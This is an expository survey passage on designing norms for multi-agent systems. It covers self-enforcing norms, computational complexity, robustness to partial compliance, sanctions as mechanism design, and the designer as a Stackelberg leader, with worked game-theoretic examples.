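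| Agent 2 must pass it on, agent 1 must keep it | 7, 0 | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Both must keep it | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Seven of the eight norms pass. The exception is the fair norm, which is the only one that benefits both agents.

The norm that both must keep the resource deserves a closer look, because it leaves both agents at the bottom of their lists. Whoever starts without the resource will never get it, and since either agent may be in that position, neither is certain of even goal 1. Yet deviating doesn't help. An agent that breaks this norm gives the resource away, which only benefits the other agent. In fact the incentives favour compliance:

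| | Agent 2 complies | Agent 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 complies** | −4, −4 | 1, −4 |
| **Agent 1 does not** | −4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent never does worse by complying, and it does better by complying when the other agent does not. The only outcome that is not an equilibrium is therefore the one in which both ignore the norm, although both would prefer that outcome to the one in which both comply.

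Many norms pass the test only because an agent does equally well by complying or deviating. Ågotnes and colleagues write that a Nash implementation gives everyone a positive incentive to comply, but their formal condition requires only that nobody gains by deviating. Under the norm that agent 1 alone must pass the resource on, agent 1 has a utility of 4 whether it complies or not. If the test required that every agent restricted by the norm lose by deviating, only two norms would pass: that agent 1 must keep the resource, and that agent 2 must. A stricter test would therefore remove the doubtful cases but still exclude the fair norm. Even these two incentives seem weak, because agent 1 benefits from the first norm only by being prevented from giving the resource away, which it could avoid without a norm.

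Whether agents will comply with a norm is therefore a separate question from whether compliance would serve the designer's value. This does not depend on the special features of the ranked goals. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma without fines, the norm "defect" is self-enforcing but works against prosperity, while the norm "cooperate" would promote prosperity but is not self-enforcing. Some norms, such as keeping right, are self-enforcing and also serve the designer's value, provided that a collision harms a robot more than driving on the left could benefit it.

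A claim that a norm produces a good equilibrium can also rest on an unstated assumption that agents obey the norm. Sun, in *Boolean Games with Norms*, defines a legal Nash equilibrium as one in which every agent uses a legal strategy and none gains by switching to another legal one. In one of Sun's examples, two agents get 2 each if both choose the first option, 3 each if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Forbidding the first option leaves one legal equilibrium, in which each gets 3. It would survive even if agents could break the norm, since an agent who broke it alone would get 0. Another example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two brothers get 3 each for protecting one another. Under the norms Sun adds, mutual protection is the only legal equilibrium in one of two senses of "legal". But either brother could get 5 by betraying the other, so this equilibrium holds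 only if both obey the norms.

### The difficulty of finding a suitable norm

Ågotnes and colleagues call a normative system individually rational if every agent is strictly better off when all comply than it would be without any norms. They consider this necessary, but not sufficient, for expecting everyone to respect a norm. In the example, only the fair norm is individually rational, and it is not a Nash implementation.

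By their definition, a normative system is Pareto efficient if no other normative system would make every agent better off. Five of the eight norms qualify, namely the three that only require passing the resource on and the two that require one agent to pass it on and the other to keep it. The usual definition is stricter, and under it those last two do not qualify on the corrected numbers. For example, when agent 1 must pass the resource on, agent 2 gets 7 whether or not it is required to keep the resource, but agent 1 gets 4 without that requirement and 0 with it.

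A computer can test a given norm for Nash implementation in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. For each agent, it calculates the agent's utility with everyone's forbidden transitions deleted, then again with that agent's own transitions restored. Finding a suitable norm is harder, because a graph with r transitions has up to 2^r sets of prohibitions.

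| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is this normative system a Nash implementation? | Polynomial |
| Is there an individually rational normative system? | NP-complete, even with one agent |
| Is this normative system Pareto efficient? | co-NP-complete, even with one agent |
| Is there a Nash implementation? | NP-complete, even with two agents |

For a problem in the class NP, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and nobody knows a method that solves any of them quickly in every case. For a co-NP-complete problem, a computer can instead quickly check a counterexample, such as a second normative system that everyone prefers to the one in question.

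The proof for individual rationality encodes a well-known logic puzzle, satisfiability, as a search for a norm. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a given formula true. Ågotnes and colleagues build a system in which a single agent can move, for each variable x, to a state labelled "x is true" or to one labelled "x is false". The agent's only nontrivial goal is that exactly one of the two states remains reachable for every variable, and that the formula holds when the reachable states set the truth values. Without norms, both states are reachable and the goal fails. Any norm that achieves it must forbid one of the two moves for each variable, and the moves left open give a solution to the puzzle. For the formula "x or y, and not x", the norm would forbid moving to "x is true" and to "y is false". A fast method for finding individually rational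 norms would therefore also solve every satisfiability puzzle quickly.

The result on Pareto efficiency follows almost directly from the one on individual rationality, because having no norms at all is Pareto efficient exactly when no individually rational normative system exists. A fast test for efficiency could therefore also be used to check quickly whether such a system exists.

A designer usually wants a Nash implementation that achieves a particular objective, since stability alone is of little use. In the 2012 lecture, Ågotnes states that deciding whether such a norm exists is also NP-complete. In the example, none exists for the objective of sharing. Only the fair norm ensures that both agents get the resource again and again, and it is the only one of the eight norms that is not a Nash implementation. The designer would have to change the game, for instance with sanctions.

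These results concern the worst case. A search program could still generate candidate norms and discard those that fail the quick test, though it would not be guaranteed to find the best one. A more practical obstacle is the size of the graph, which lists every state separately. A system with 20 independent yes-or-no features already has about a million states.

The kind of goals agents have also affects how difficult compliance is. Ågotnes and colleagues show that deleting transitions can never falsify a purely universal goal, which is about what happens in every course of events (such as never colliding), but can falsify a goal about what remains possible (such as being able to reach the loading bay). So if all the agents' goals are universal, no agent in this model ever gains by deviating, and every normative system is a Nash implementation. The fair norm fails because goal 7 includes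 the possibility of holding the resource for ever, which an agent gives up by complying. This result also has the oddity noted earlier. An agent that wants to hold the resource at all times has a universal goal and would in practice be strongly tempted to keep the resource, but the model leaves out this temptation because the agent might also give it away.

### When only some agents comply

A Nash implementation removes the incentive to break norms when everyone else complies. Agents may still fail to comply by accident, because a message about the rules never reached them, or irrationally, as a computer virus does. *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2009) adds that for some objectives no incentive-compatible normative system exists, and that penalties are hard to impose in large open networks, for instance across national borders.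 The paper therefore examines how much non-compliance can occur before a normative system stops achieving its objective.

Their example is a computer room with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. They take turns. Background rules make them pick up only useful equipment, one item at a time. The norm under study is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it at its next turn. The objective is for each agent to repeatedly hold all the equipment it needs at the same time.

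A group of agents is necessary if the objective fails whenever any of them does not comply. Agents a and b are necessary here, because either could keep the only printer forever. A group is sufficient if its compliance achieves the objective whatever the others do. Agents a and b are not sufficient, because c and d could keep both scanners and leave b without one. Adding either c or d makes the group sufficient.

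Ågotnes and colleagues measure robustness by resilience, the largest number of non-compliant agents that the system can tolerate, whoever they are. In the computer room the resilience is 0, because the system fails if either a or b defects. If a leaves, compliance by any two of the remaining three agents is enough, so the resilience rises to 1. If a returns and each of the four agents needs only a PC, the resilience is 2, because two defectors can keep a PC each while the others take turns with the third. The same norm therefore tolerates no defectors, a third of the population or half of it, depending on how scarce the equipment is. A designer who knows only what proportion of agents will comply can't predict whether the norm will work, since one defector with the printer does more damage than one with a scanner.

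Extra compliance can make an objective fail. Suppose a norm requires both agents to keep the resource, agent 1 holds it, and the objective is that agent 2 might get it. If only agent 2 complies, the objective holds because agent 1 can still hand the resource over, but it fails if agent 1 complies too. A designer who wants to confirm that a group is sufficient may therefore have to check the group together with every combination of additional compliers, and this problem is co-NP-complete. For universal objectives, checking the group on its own is enough. Designing a normative system that works whenever a given group of reliable agents complies is probably harder still; the problem belongs to a complexity class one level above NP and co-NP.

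Many safety requirements cannot be stated as just a list of agents or a number. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a plant that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They develop a logic for expressing such conditions and checking them against the model.

Robustness and self-enforcement can conflict. The proof that finding a Nash implementation is NP-complete uses a system in which compliance is stable because both agents lose their best goal if either defects. Such a system has a resilience of 0. In the room where everyone needs only a PC, the objective survives two defectors, but each agent then has less reason to think that its own compliance matters. An agent that wants to keep a PC permanently can do so, and the objective fails only when a third agent does the same.

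### What a single yes or no leaves out

In these models, agents decide about compliance once, in advance and for the entire normative system, whereas real agents can wait to see what others do. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent might cooperate for as long as the other one does, and the prospect of losing that cooperation can deter defection. The compliance game has no such strategy. The 2009 logic can describe agents that start complying later, but an agent that has started can never stop, and its inventors suggest adding a way to release agents from compliance. Conditional compliance would achieve little for the shared resource, though, because once agent 2 decides to keep the resource, agent 1 has no moves left with which to retaliate.

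In *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems*, Knobbout and Dastani (2012) distinguish seven kinds of compliance. These include groups in which everyone obeys their individual norms, groups in which at least one member does so at any given moment, and groups that ignore norms. They also let agents move simultaneously and address some norms to groups. In their example, two trains stand at opposite ends of a single-track tunnel, and each driver can wait or go. One norm forbids the pair to go at the same time. Another forbids driver 2 to wait while the other train has yet to pass. If driver 2 obeys this individual norm by going, driver 1 can ensure a safe passage by waiting. Driver 2 cannot ensure one while obeying, because driver 1 alone then determines whether the pair violates its joint norm. It therefore makes little sense to ask simply whether driver 2 complies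 with the normative system, since the answer depends partly on what driver 1 does.

Dyrkolbotn and Kaźmierczak (2014), in *Playing with Norms*, criticise this line of research for representing a norm as a fixed list of forbidden actions for each agent in each state. Such a list cannot express a norm whose content depends on what others are doing, such as driving on whichever side the other cars use. They propose norms that make each agent's list depend on the others' actions, and norms that directly forbid combinations of actions. The two forms are equivalent if everyone complies, but not under partial compliance.

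They also complain that the calculations become infeasible with many agents. They avoid this by considering only systems in which the next state depends on how many agents take each action, not on who takes it. With 200 taxpayers, there would then be 201 cases to distinguish at each step instead of 2^200. In the tax model, however, agents differ in wealth, so it matters who evades. A designer could count the evaders in each of the five wealth segments separately, but that would leave about 116 million cases.

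Norms can also change as the system runs. The 2007 model cannot express a rule that an agent may keep the resource for three turns and must then pass it on, unless its states record the number of turns. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) adds this memory as a "normative state" that determines which actions are currently forbidden. Finding a suitable normative system then becomes EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. Other work studies whether norms remain stable as the population gradually changes, and some of it still assumes obedience. In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017), agents tend to switch to norms that serve them better but always comply with the ones they currently hold.

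## Norms and sanctions as a mechanism design problem

In the shared-resource example, the only norm that guaranteed sharing was also the only one that the agents had a reason to break. A designer who wants the resource shared therefore has to change the game as well as announce a norm. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested play yields a desired outcome. Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design*, proposed treating norm design the same way. They start from a social choice function, which assigns a desired outcome to each preference profile (a combination of preferences the agents might have). The designer chooses the rules, called the mechanism, and an equilibrium concept such as Nash equilibrium predicts how agents with given preferences will play. The mechanism implements the social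 choice function if the predicted play leads to the desired outcome for every profile.

The outcome a designer wants depends on preferences the designer usually can't see. Suppose a seller wants an item to go to the bidder who values it most. If the highest bidder pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, so the item may go to someone who values it less. If the highest bidder instead pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by misstating their valuation, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Economists call a mechanism incentive compatible if no agent can do better than by reporting its true preferences.

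### Asking agents what they want

Ågotnes applied this idea to the choice of a social law in the 2012 lectures. Each agent declares a list of goals with a numerical weight for each, and a law is worth the weights of the goals it achieves minus the weights of those it destroys. Unlike the ranks in normative system games, these numbers can be added across agents. In the example, a system moves between two states, s and t. Agent 1 mainly wants to be certain that the system will return to s, and agent 2 mainly wants to prevent that certainty. Four of the options are worth the following to them:

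| Law | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The system may not stay in t | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| The system may not move from s to t | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| The system may not stay in s | −2 | 0 | −2 |

A designer who picks the law with the highest declared total would choose the ban on staying in t. Agent 2 could block it by declaring a weight of 5 instead of 3 for its main goal, lowering the ban's total to −1. Agents can also hide goals or invent new ones.

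Ågotnes's remedy is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which each agent pays for the loss that its declaration causes the others. If both agents are honest, the ban wins. Agent 1 then pays 3, the loss that agent 2 would have avoided if agent 1 had declared nothing, and agent 2 pays nothing. If agent 2 exaggerates, it avoids the loss of 3 but pays 4, the amount that agent 1 misses out on, so honesty is the better choice.

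Agent 2 still ends up 3 worse off than with no law, since agent 1's payment goes to the designer. Agent 2 would therefore rather not take part, and incentive compatibility doesn't give it a reason to. The mechanism also assumes that the agents obey whichever law wins. If agent 2 controls what happens in t and can break the law, its earlier honest declaration will not stop it from staying in t.

Under a standard result called the revelation principle, any outcome a designer can achieve in an equilibrium of some mechanism can also be achieved by asking agents for their preferences, in an equilibrium where everyone tells the truth. To see why, take any mechanism in which the agents play an equilibrium that depends on their preferences. The designer could replace it with a program that takes each agent's reported preferences and plays the matching equilibrium strategy on its behalf. Lying would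 only make the program play a different strategy for that agent, which wouldn't help because the original strategies were in equilibrium. The principle has two limits that matter for norms. It preserves one equilibrium but doesn't rule out others, and it requires a central program that can act for the agents.

### Norms that rewrite the states of a game

In a society governed by norms, the agents act for themselves, so the designer needs a different kind of mechanism. Bulling and Dastani developed one, also in 2011, in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*. Their environment is a game in which all agents act simultaneously. A state is a list of the facts true at that moment, and the designer specifies when each combination of actions is possible and which facts it changes.

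A norm consists of two kinds of if–then rule. A counts-as rule marks certain states as violations. For example, a car parked without payment counts as a parking violation. A sanction rule attaches a consequence to a violation, such as a fine of 50 euros. The designer imposes the norms by applying these rules to every state, which changes the facts in the states that contain violations. In the resulting game, some actions may become impossible and others possible, whereas in normative system games a norm can only remove transitions.

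The agents care about runs, which are infinite courses of events. Each agent has an ordered list of formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "p is always true" or "p is eventually true" about a single run. Each formula has a number attached, and a run is worth the number of the first formula on the list that it satisfies. The designer's wishes take the form of a function f that assigns to each preference profile a formula describing the acceptable runs. Let M be the environment, N the norms and Prefs the set of profiles that the designer considers possible. The norms implement f in Nash equilibrium if

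for every profile γ in Prefs and every Nash equilibrium σ of M with N: the run produced by σ satisfies f(γ).

In Bulling and Dastani's example, two agents each show heads or tails, and the result determines which of two lamps come on, where each lamp stands for a fact that is true when the lamp is on. After each round the lamps go out and the game starts again. Strategies have no memory, so each agent shows the same side every time. The designer wants the lamps never to be on together, and considers two preference profiles possible. In the first, agent 1 wants both lamps on together at some point, and agent 2 wants lamp 2 on at some point. In the second, agent 1 wants lamp 1 always to stay off, and agent 2 wants a lamp to come on at some point but never both together.

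| Agent 1 and agent 2 show | Lamps on | Payoffs, first profile | Payoffs, second profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | none | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| heads, tails | both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| tails, heads | both | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| tails, tails | lamp 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Under the first profile, the agents want what the designer wants to prevent, and the only equilibria are the two in which they show different sides. Bulling and Dastani add a norm that makes having both lamps on a violation, with the sanction that lamp 1 goes off. This removes the state with both lamps on. Agents can take a combination of actions only if the state it leads to exists, so they can no longer show different sides, and the model gives each of them −1 for trying. Under either profile, the only remaining equilibria are both heads and both tails. Neither turns both lamps on, so the norm implements the designer's wish.

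The rule has the form of a sanction but works as regimentation. It removes the state with both lamps on, so no run can contain that state, whatever the agents want, and there is no need to work out the equilibria. The parking fine is a better test of the idea, provided that drivers can still park without paying and are then fined, as the rule evidently intends. Suppose a driver assigns 3 to parking without paying and not being fined, 2 to paying, and 1 to parking without paying and being fined. With the fine in place, this driver pays. A second driver, perhaps in a company car, assigns 2 to parking without paying and 1 to paying, with no mention of fines, and so parks without paying despite the rule. The norm therefore implements "nobody parks without paying" if Prefs contains only drivers of the first kind, but fails if it includes even one of the second.

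Bulling and Dastani are aware of this and suggest modelling agents that are insensitive to norms by giving them preferences only over facts that norms can't change. They also concede that their norms are very powerful, since a norm can change any fact in the environment and can steer agents almost anywhere. They propose limiting norms to a subset of the facts. For example, a city can add a fine to a driver's record, but it can't change the fact that the car was parked.

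Checking whether given norms implement a given wish is harder than the compliance test for normative system games. That test involved one combination of strategies, universal compliance, and one deviation for each agent. Here, a computer has to search all combinations of strategies for those that produce an unacceptable run, and search all deviations from each of those to see whether it is an equilibrium. Bulling and Dastani proved that this problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes with NP on the first level. Deciding whether any suitable norms exist adds a search over norms and is complete for the third level. In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) found the same two levels for the full version of the theory and remarked that related problems are about as hard.

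### One good equilibrium or only good ones

Before the designer adds the norm, the lamp game under the second profile has two equilibria that the designer accepts, both heads and both tails. Heads from agent 1 and tails from agent 2 is also an equilibrium, but the designer does not accept it. Both agents get 0 there, and neither can get more by switching alone, because agent 1 gains only if both show heads and agent 2 only if both show tails. The designer therefore needs the norm if every equilibrium must be good, but not if one good equilibrium is enough.

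*Equilibrium Design for Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2019) calls the two requirements weak and strong implementation. Its designer offers subsidies instead of imposing norms, each tied to one agent and one state, out of a limited budget. The one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 6, 9, 3 and 0 shows how the requirements differ in price. (The paper studies endless games, where agents can also punish each other for past behaviour.) To make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, the designer has to offer each agent 3 for it, which raises the payoff from 6 to the 9 that a lone defector would get. This takes a budget of 6, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. To remove it without creating another bad one, the designer has to offer agent A 4 for cooperating when B defects, and raise B's subsidy for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4. With whole-number subsidies, the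 cheapest scheme needs a budget of 11, almost twice as much. The budget must cover the 4 promised to A for cooperating alone, even though the designer never has to pay it.

Strong implementation, as Gutierrez and colleagues define it, also requires that at least one equilibrium exist. Bulling and Dastani's 2011 definition lacks this condition, which matters when agents can't randomise. In a game where one agent wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, one of them always wants to switch, so there is no equilibrium. It is then trivially true that every equilibrium satisfies the designer's wish, so any norms at all meet the 2011 definition, and a designer who relied on it would learn nothing about what the agents will do.

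The appropriate requirement depends on whether the designer can influence which equilibrium the agents settle on. If the designer can recommend a strategy to everyone and they expect each other to follow it, one good equilibrium may be enough, since no agent gains by being the only one to ignore the recommendation. Programmers working separately for different companies may not expect this of each other, and then the stronger requirement seems right. It corresponds to reporting the lowest alignment score across equilibria as a guarantee, whereas weak implementation corresponds to reporting the highest.

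### Taking actions away until the equilibrium is good

Perelli studies a designer who can only forbid actions, and whose prohibitions can't be broken, and calls the problem normative synthesis. In one of its two main versions, the designer must create an equilibrium that satisfies their goal. In the other, they must remove every equilibrium that doesn't.

In the running example, two agents share files through a server. At each step, each agent may upload a piece of data, which the other automatically downloads one step later. Each agent wants to keep receiving data forever, and the designer wants to prevent simultaneous downloads so that the system isn't overloaded. If the agents take turns uploading, they and the designer are all satisfied, and neither agent has a reason to deviate. If both upload at every step, the agents are still satisfied, so this is also an equilibrium, but the downloads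 collide. The first version of the problem therefore needs no norm. For the second, Perelli blocks agent 1's uploads at odd steps and agent 2's at even steps, so the downloads can never coincide.

This norm leaves in place an equilibrium in which neither agent ever uploads anything. An agent's uploads benefit only the other agent, so neither gains by starting. The designer's formula still holds, because downloads that never happen can't coincide, but the network doesn't work. The designer presumably also wanted both agents to keep receiving data. If the formula required this, the norm would also have to block the option of not uploading, at least from time to time.

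Perelli proves that if the designer can switch off any action at any step, and at least one run satisfies the designer's wish, then some norm leaves only that run. At each step, the norm blocks every action except the one the run requires. Each agent has only one strategy left, so the run is the only equilibrium, whatever the agents want. With this much control, finding a norm is also no harder than deciding whether a suitable run exists, which is PSPACE-complete and so can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The doubly and triply exponential running times arise when the designer can switch off only some actions and has to rely on incentives for the rest.

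Since full control always works, the practical question is how little control is enough. Perelli models the cost of control in two ways. In the first model, the designer pays once for each action that the norm is able to block, as when engineers have to build a switch into the software. The search starts with the cheapest set of switches and tries more expensive ones until a set allows a suitable norm. In the second model, blocking uses energy every time. A generator supplies a fixed amount per step, a battery stores a limited surplus, and the norm may never use more than is available. If blocking an upload uses 3 units and the generator supplies 2 per step, the file-sharing norm would soon run out of energy because it blocks one upload at every step.

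In both of Perelli's models, the designer's goal is fixed. In the first, the designer looks for the least costly way to achieve it, and in the second, the designer checks whether any norm can achieve it with the energy available. Ågotnes also considers a designer who weighs benefits against costs. In one example with seven desirable properties, the only law that secures all seven brings a benefit of 216 and costs 114, for a net value of 102. A designer who maximised alignment and ignored cost would choose this law, but having no law at all is worth 110, because the most valuable property already holds without one. The best laws are worth 137, and one of them secures only three of the properties.

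### Designing for agents with unknown preferences

Every method so far uses the agents' preferences, either by asking for them or by assuming that the designer knows which preferences are possible. Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues present a method in *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems* that needs only the available actions, the norms already in force and the designer's objective. They argue that the designer often has no information about the agents' goals in open systems, where different organisations build the agents.

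The objectives concern what agents are able to do. A strategic permission requires that a group have a way to achieve something whatever the others do. For example, ambulances must be able to park in their places at the hospital. A strategic prohibition requires that a group have no such way. For example, a set of young offenders must be unable to organise a road race. Banning everyone from driving fast would achieve the second objective but would also stop ambulances from hurrying, so a better norm bans only the offenders from driving fast.

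The norms are dynamic, meaning that they have their own memory and can forbid an action in a state at one time but allow it in the same state at another. Alechina and colleagues illustrate this with two agents. Agent 2 can ask for work or wait, and agent 1 can only wait. If agent 2 asks, the next state is work, and if both wait, it is rest. The designer wants agent 1 to be able to rest for two steps after any work. Agent 2 could prevent this by always asking, so the norm makes it wait for two steps after each request. A norm without memory would have to treat the first and second steps of rest alike. It would therefore have to forbid asking in the rest state altogether, and agent 2 could never ask again after the first rest.

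Because this approach doesn't need to know agents' preferences, it doesn't predict their behaviour and can't give an alignment score for it. A strategic permission guarantees that agent 1 can rest, but not that it will. The approach also depends on regimentation. Alechina and colleagues say they could easily adapt the method to norms with sanctions. The program could attach a fine to each forbidden action, but the guarantee would no longer hold, because a fine stops only agents who mind it enough.

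Grossi and colleagues observe that policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes, while most people prefer enforcement by punishment as long as the legal system is reliable. Regimentation also requires the designer to control the agents' actions but not to know their preferences, while punishment requires the designer to know enough about those preferences to set the sanction, and to have a way to detect violations.

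Grossi and colleagues describe an intermediate method that they call retarded preconditions, in which an agent may act freely but the system undoes the action if the result is unacceptable. If a norm forbids throwing a six, for example, the only way to regiment it beforehand is to forbid throwing the die. With retarded preconditions, the player may throw and the system cancels any six. Databases work like this when they reverse an update that conflicts with another one. The method needs no knowledge of preferences either, but it works only where actions are reversible, so it can't be applied to a robot's collisions.

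They also hold that a designer can choose the norms first and how to implement them afterwards, and so can replace a failed method without changing the norm. This is convenient for software, but it doesn't fit the tax model, where no fine can make a risk-neutral agent pay a tax of 72%. If the designer in that model can't regiment payment, they have to choose the tax and the punishment together.

### How far the comparison with economics holds

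Mechanism design helps a norm designer state the problem clearly by separating the goal, the rules, and the prediction of how agents will respond to those rules. Economists' designs for auctions and voting are less useful for norms, because they rely on assumptions that often do not hold there.

Norm design differs from mechanism design in economics by degree, in how much of the game the designer controls. An auctioneer writes all the rules of an auction, and bidders can only bid within it. Someone who designs norms for robots or taxpayers starts with an existing game, in which the robots can already collide and the taxpayers can already hide money, and can change only part of it. This limit matters because Perelli's theorem shows that a designer with complete control can enforce every achievable goal. Economic designers can face similar limits, since bidders can collude outside the auction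 and a government that taxes pollution is also modifying an existing game.

Payments are a more serious difference. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism makes honesty worthwhile by charging agents in a currency they all value. Software agents may own nothing or have no use for money, as with the driver whose preferences do not include fines. Without payments, asking agents for their preferences is much less useful. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if there are at least three possible outcomes and agents may rank them in any order, the only rules under which no agent can gain by lying are those that always give one fixed agent its favourite outcome. The two-state example above already has more than three possible laws. Designers can avoid this result if they know that preferences are of a restricted kind, but that requires the knowledge they were trying to obtain.

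Economists usually assume that the designer doesn't know each agent's preferences but does know which ones are possible. Bulling and Dastani make the same assumption with their set Prefs, but their agents report nothing, so one set of norms has to work for every preference profile in the set. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that the designer knows the entire game, including its payoffs. Under either assumption, if the designer leaves out a type of agent that really exists, the norms may work in every case the designer checked and still fail in use. If the designer instead allows for every conceivable preference, the set includes agents that want to commit the violation whatever the sanction, and only regimentation will stop them. So the less a designer knows about what the agents want, the more actions the designer has to make impossible to give the same guarantee.

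## The designer as leader, the agents as followers

A designer who knows roughly what the agents want can predict how they will respond to each candidate normative system and build that prediction into the search. The problem then has two levels. On the lower level, the agents settle into an equilibrium σ(N) of the game that the normative system N creates. On the upper level, the designer chooses the system whose equilibrium scores best:

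N* = arg max_N Algn_eq(N, v)

Here Algn_eq is the alignment in equilibrium, as before. A search with fixed behaviour computes the score in the same way, but replaces σ(N) with a behaviour σ₀ that is the same for every N. The two searches can choose different norms. Suppose that in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma the designer detects every defection, chooses the size of the fine, and prefers the smaller fine when two score the same. Money paid in fines still counts towards the society's prosperity. Every fine then scores 1 if the simulated agents always cooperate and −1 if they always defect, so the fixed-behaviour search picks a fine of zero in both cases. A fine promotes prosperity only by changing what agents do, and both simulations hold that fixed. The two-level search finds that agents cooperate once the fine exceeds 3.

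In a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits first and the followers respond to what they see.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made the general argument against treating behaviour as fixed in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments relied on statistical models whose equations described how households and firms had behaved in the past. To evaluate a new policy, an economist changed the policy in the model and kept the equations the same. Lucas objected that the equations summarise decisions people made while expecting the old policy. In past data, for example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The usual remedy is to hold fixed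 only what the policy doesn't change, such as people's tastes, and to derive their behaviour from that.

In the tax model of Montes and Sierra, honest taxpayers always pay, and this rule is an equation of the kind Lucas criticised. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) keeps the rule, but extends the model to five values and gives most of the wealth groups a wish of their own. The richest group wants the largest possible share of total wealth, and the poorest wants a low tax rate. These wishes enter the function that the search maximises, but they don't affect what the agents do. An agent in the richest group still pays whatever its group owes, unless the program has marked it as an evader.

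Training simulated agents to imitate real people doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the people in the data were living under different rules. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, call this a paradox, because a designer needs a good model of people to find a good mechanism, but needs the mechanism to collect data for the model. They describe a project that dealt with this in repeated cycles, using a game in which players decide how much of their money to put into a common fund and a program redistributes the fund. The researchers started with a random redistribution rule, recorded how people played and voted, and trained simulated players to imitate them. They then designed a rule that the simulated players would vote for, tried it on new people, and repeated the process. After about seven cycles, their rule was more popular than strong human-designed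 alternatives. Presumably it helped that each rule was a modest revision of the last, so the simulated players never had to predict behaviour far outside their data.

A designer can also search for the best norm system while holding agents' behaviour fixed, then check whether agents in equilibrium under the selected system would behave as the simulation assumed. This check can confirm the selected system's score, but not that it is better than the systems the search rejected.

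### Moving first and being believed

As leader, the designer has to predict how the agents will respond, and the agents have to be able to rely on the norms staying as announced. In an invented example, an agent can do a job that produces 10 units of wealth and takes effort worth 4, or it can rest and produce nothing. The designer taxes what the agent produces at either 30% or 70%, gives the revenue to the poor, and wants to raise as much as possible. The designer's revenue comes first in each cell.

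| | Agent works | Agent rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Tax of 30%** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Tax of 70%** | 7, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the designer and the agent choose simultaneously, the agent doesn't work in any equilibrium. Whenever there is a chance that the agent works, the designer prefers the 70% tax, and at 70% the agent would rather rest, so revenue is zero. If the designer instead announces 30% first and cannot change it, the agent works and revenue is 3. The designer gains by giving up the option of a 70% tax, because the agent was resting because of that option.

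If the designer can revise the tax after the agent has done the work, the agent has no reason to believe the announcement. It foresees that taking 7 will then be better for the designer than taking 3, so it rests. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. This can happen even with an honest designer, since the higher tax really does serve the value better once the wealth exists. An automated designer that recomputes the best norms from the current state at every step would have the same problem. The regulator in Riad and colleagues' procedure works this way, optimising the norms again in each iteration and announcing the result. This could do a lot of harm among agents who look ahead, though it does none among agents who don't respond to anything.

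Committing to a rule about revisions is better than never revising the norms, because the designer can still correct mistakes. In the example, a rule that a new tax rate applies only to work the agent has not yet done would be enough. Reputation can also help. If the agent would never work again after a broken promise, the designer gains 4 once by breaking it and then loses 3 in every later round, so a patient designer keeps the promise.

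Many norms commit the designer to a way of responding to agents, not just to a single number. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the ordinary Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to an action, from the reverse Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a policy for responding to whatever the followers do. A fine is such a policy. It deters agents only if they expect the designer to enforce it. But checking for violations takes resources, so the designer has a reason to stop once everyone complies. Game theorists study this conflict as the inspection game.

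### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

The formula for N* assumes that each normative system leads to a single equilibrium σ(N). If there are several, the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. Let E(N) be the set of equilibria under N, and let Algn(N, σ, v) be the alignment if the agents play σ. The optimistic designer solves

max_N max_{σ in E(N)} Algn(N, σ, v),

and the pessimistic designer solves

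max_N min_{σ in E(N)} Algn(N, σ, v).

*Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) gives the usual names for the case of one follower. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, a follower with several equally good responses picks the one the leader likes best, and in a weak one it picks the one the leader likes least. The strong version is the optimistic one, so it corresponds to what Gutierrez and colleagues call weak implementation.

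In the Prisoner's Dilemma with certain detection, the two designers part ways at a fine of exactly 3:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 6 |
| **A defects** | 6, 0 | 0, 0 |

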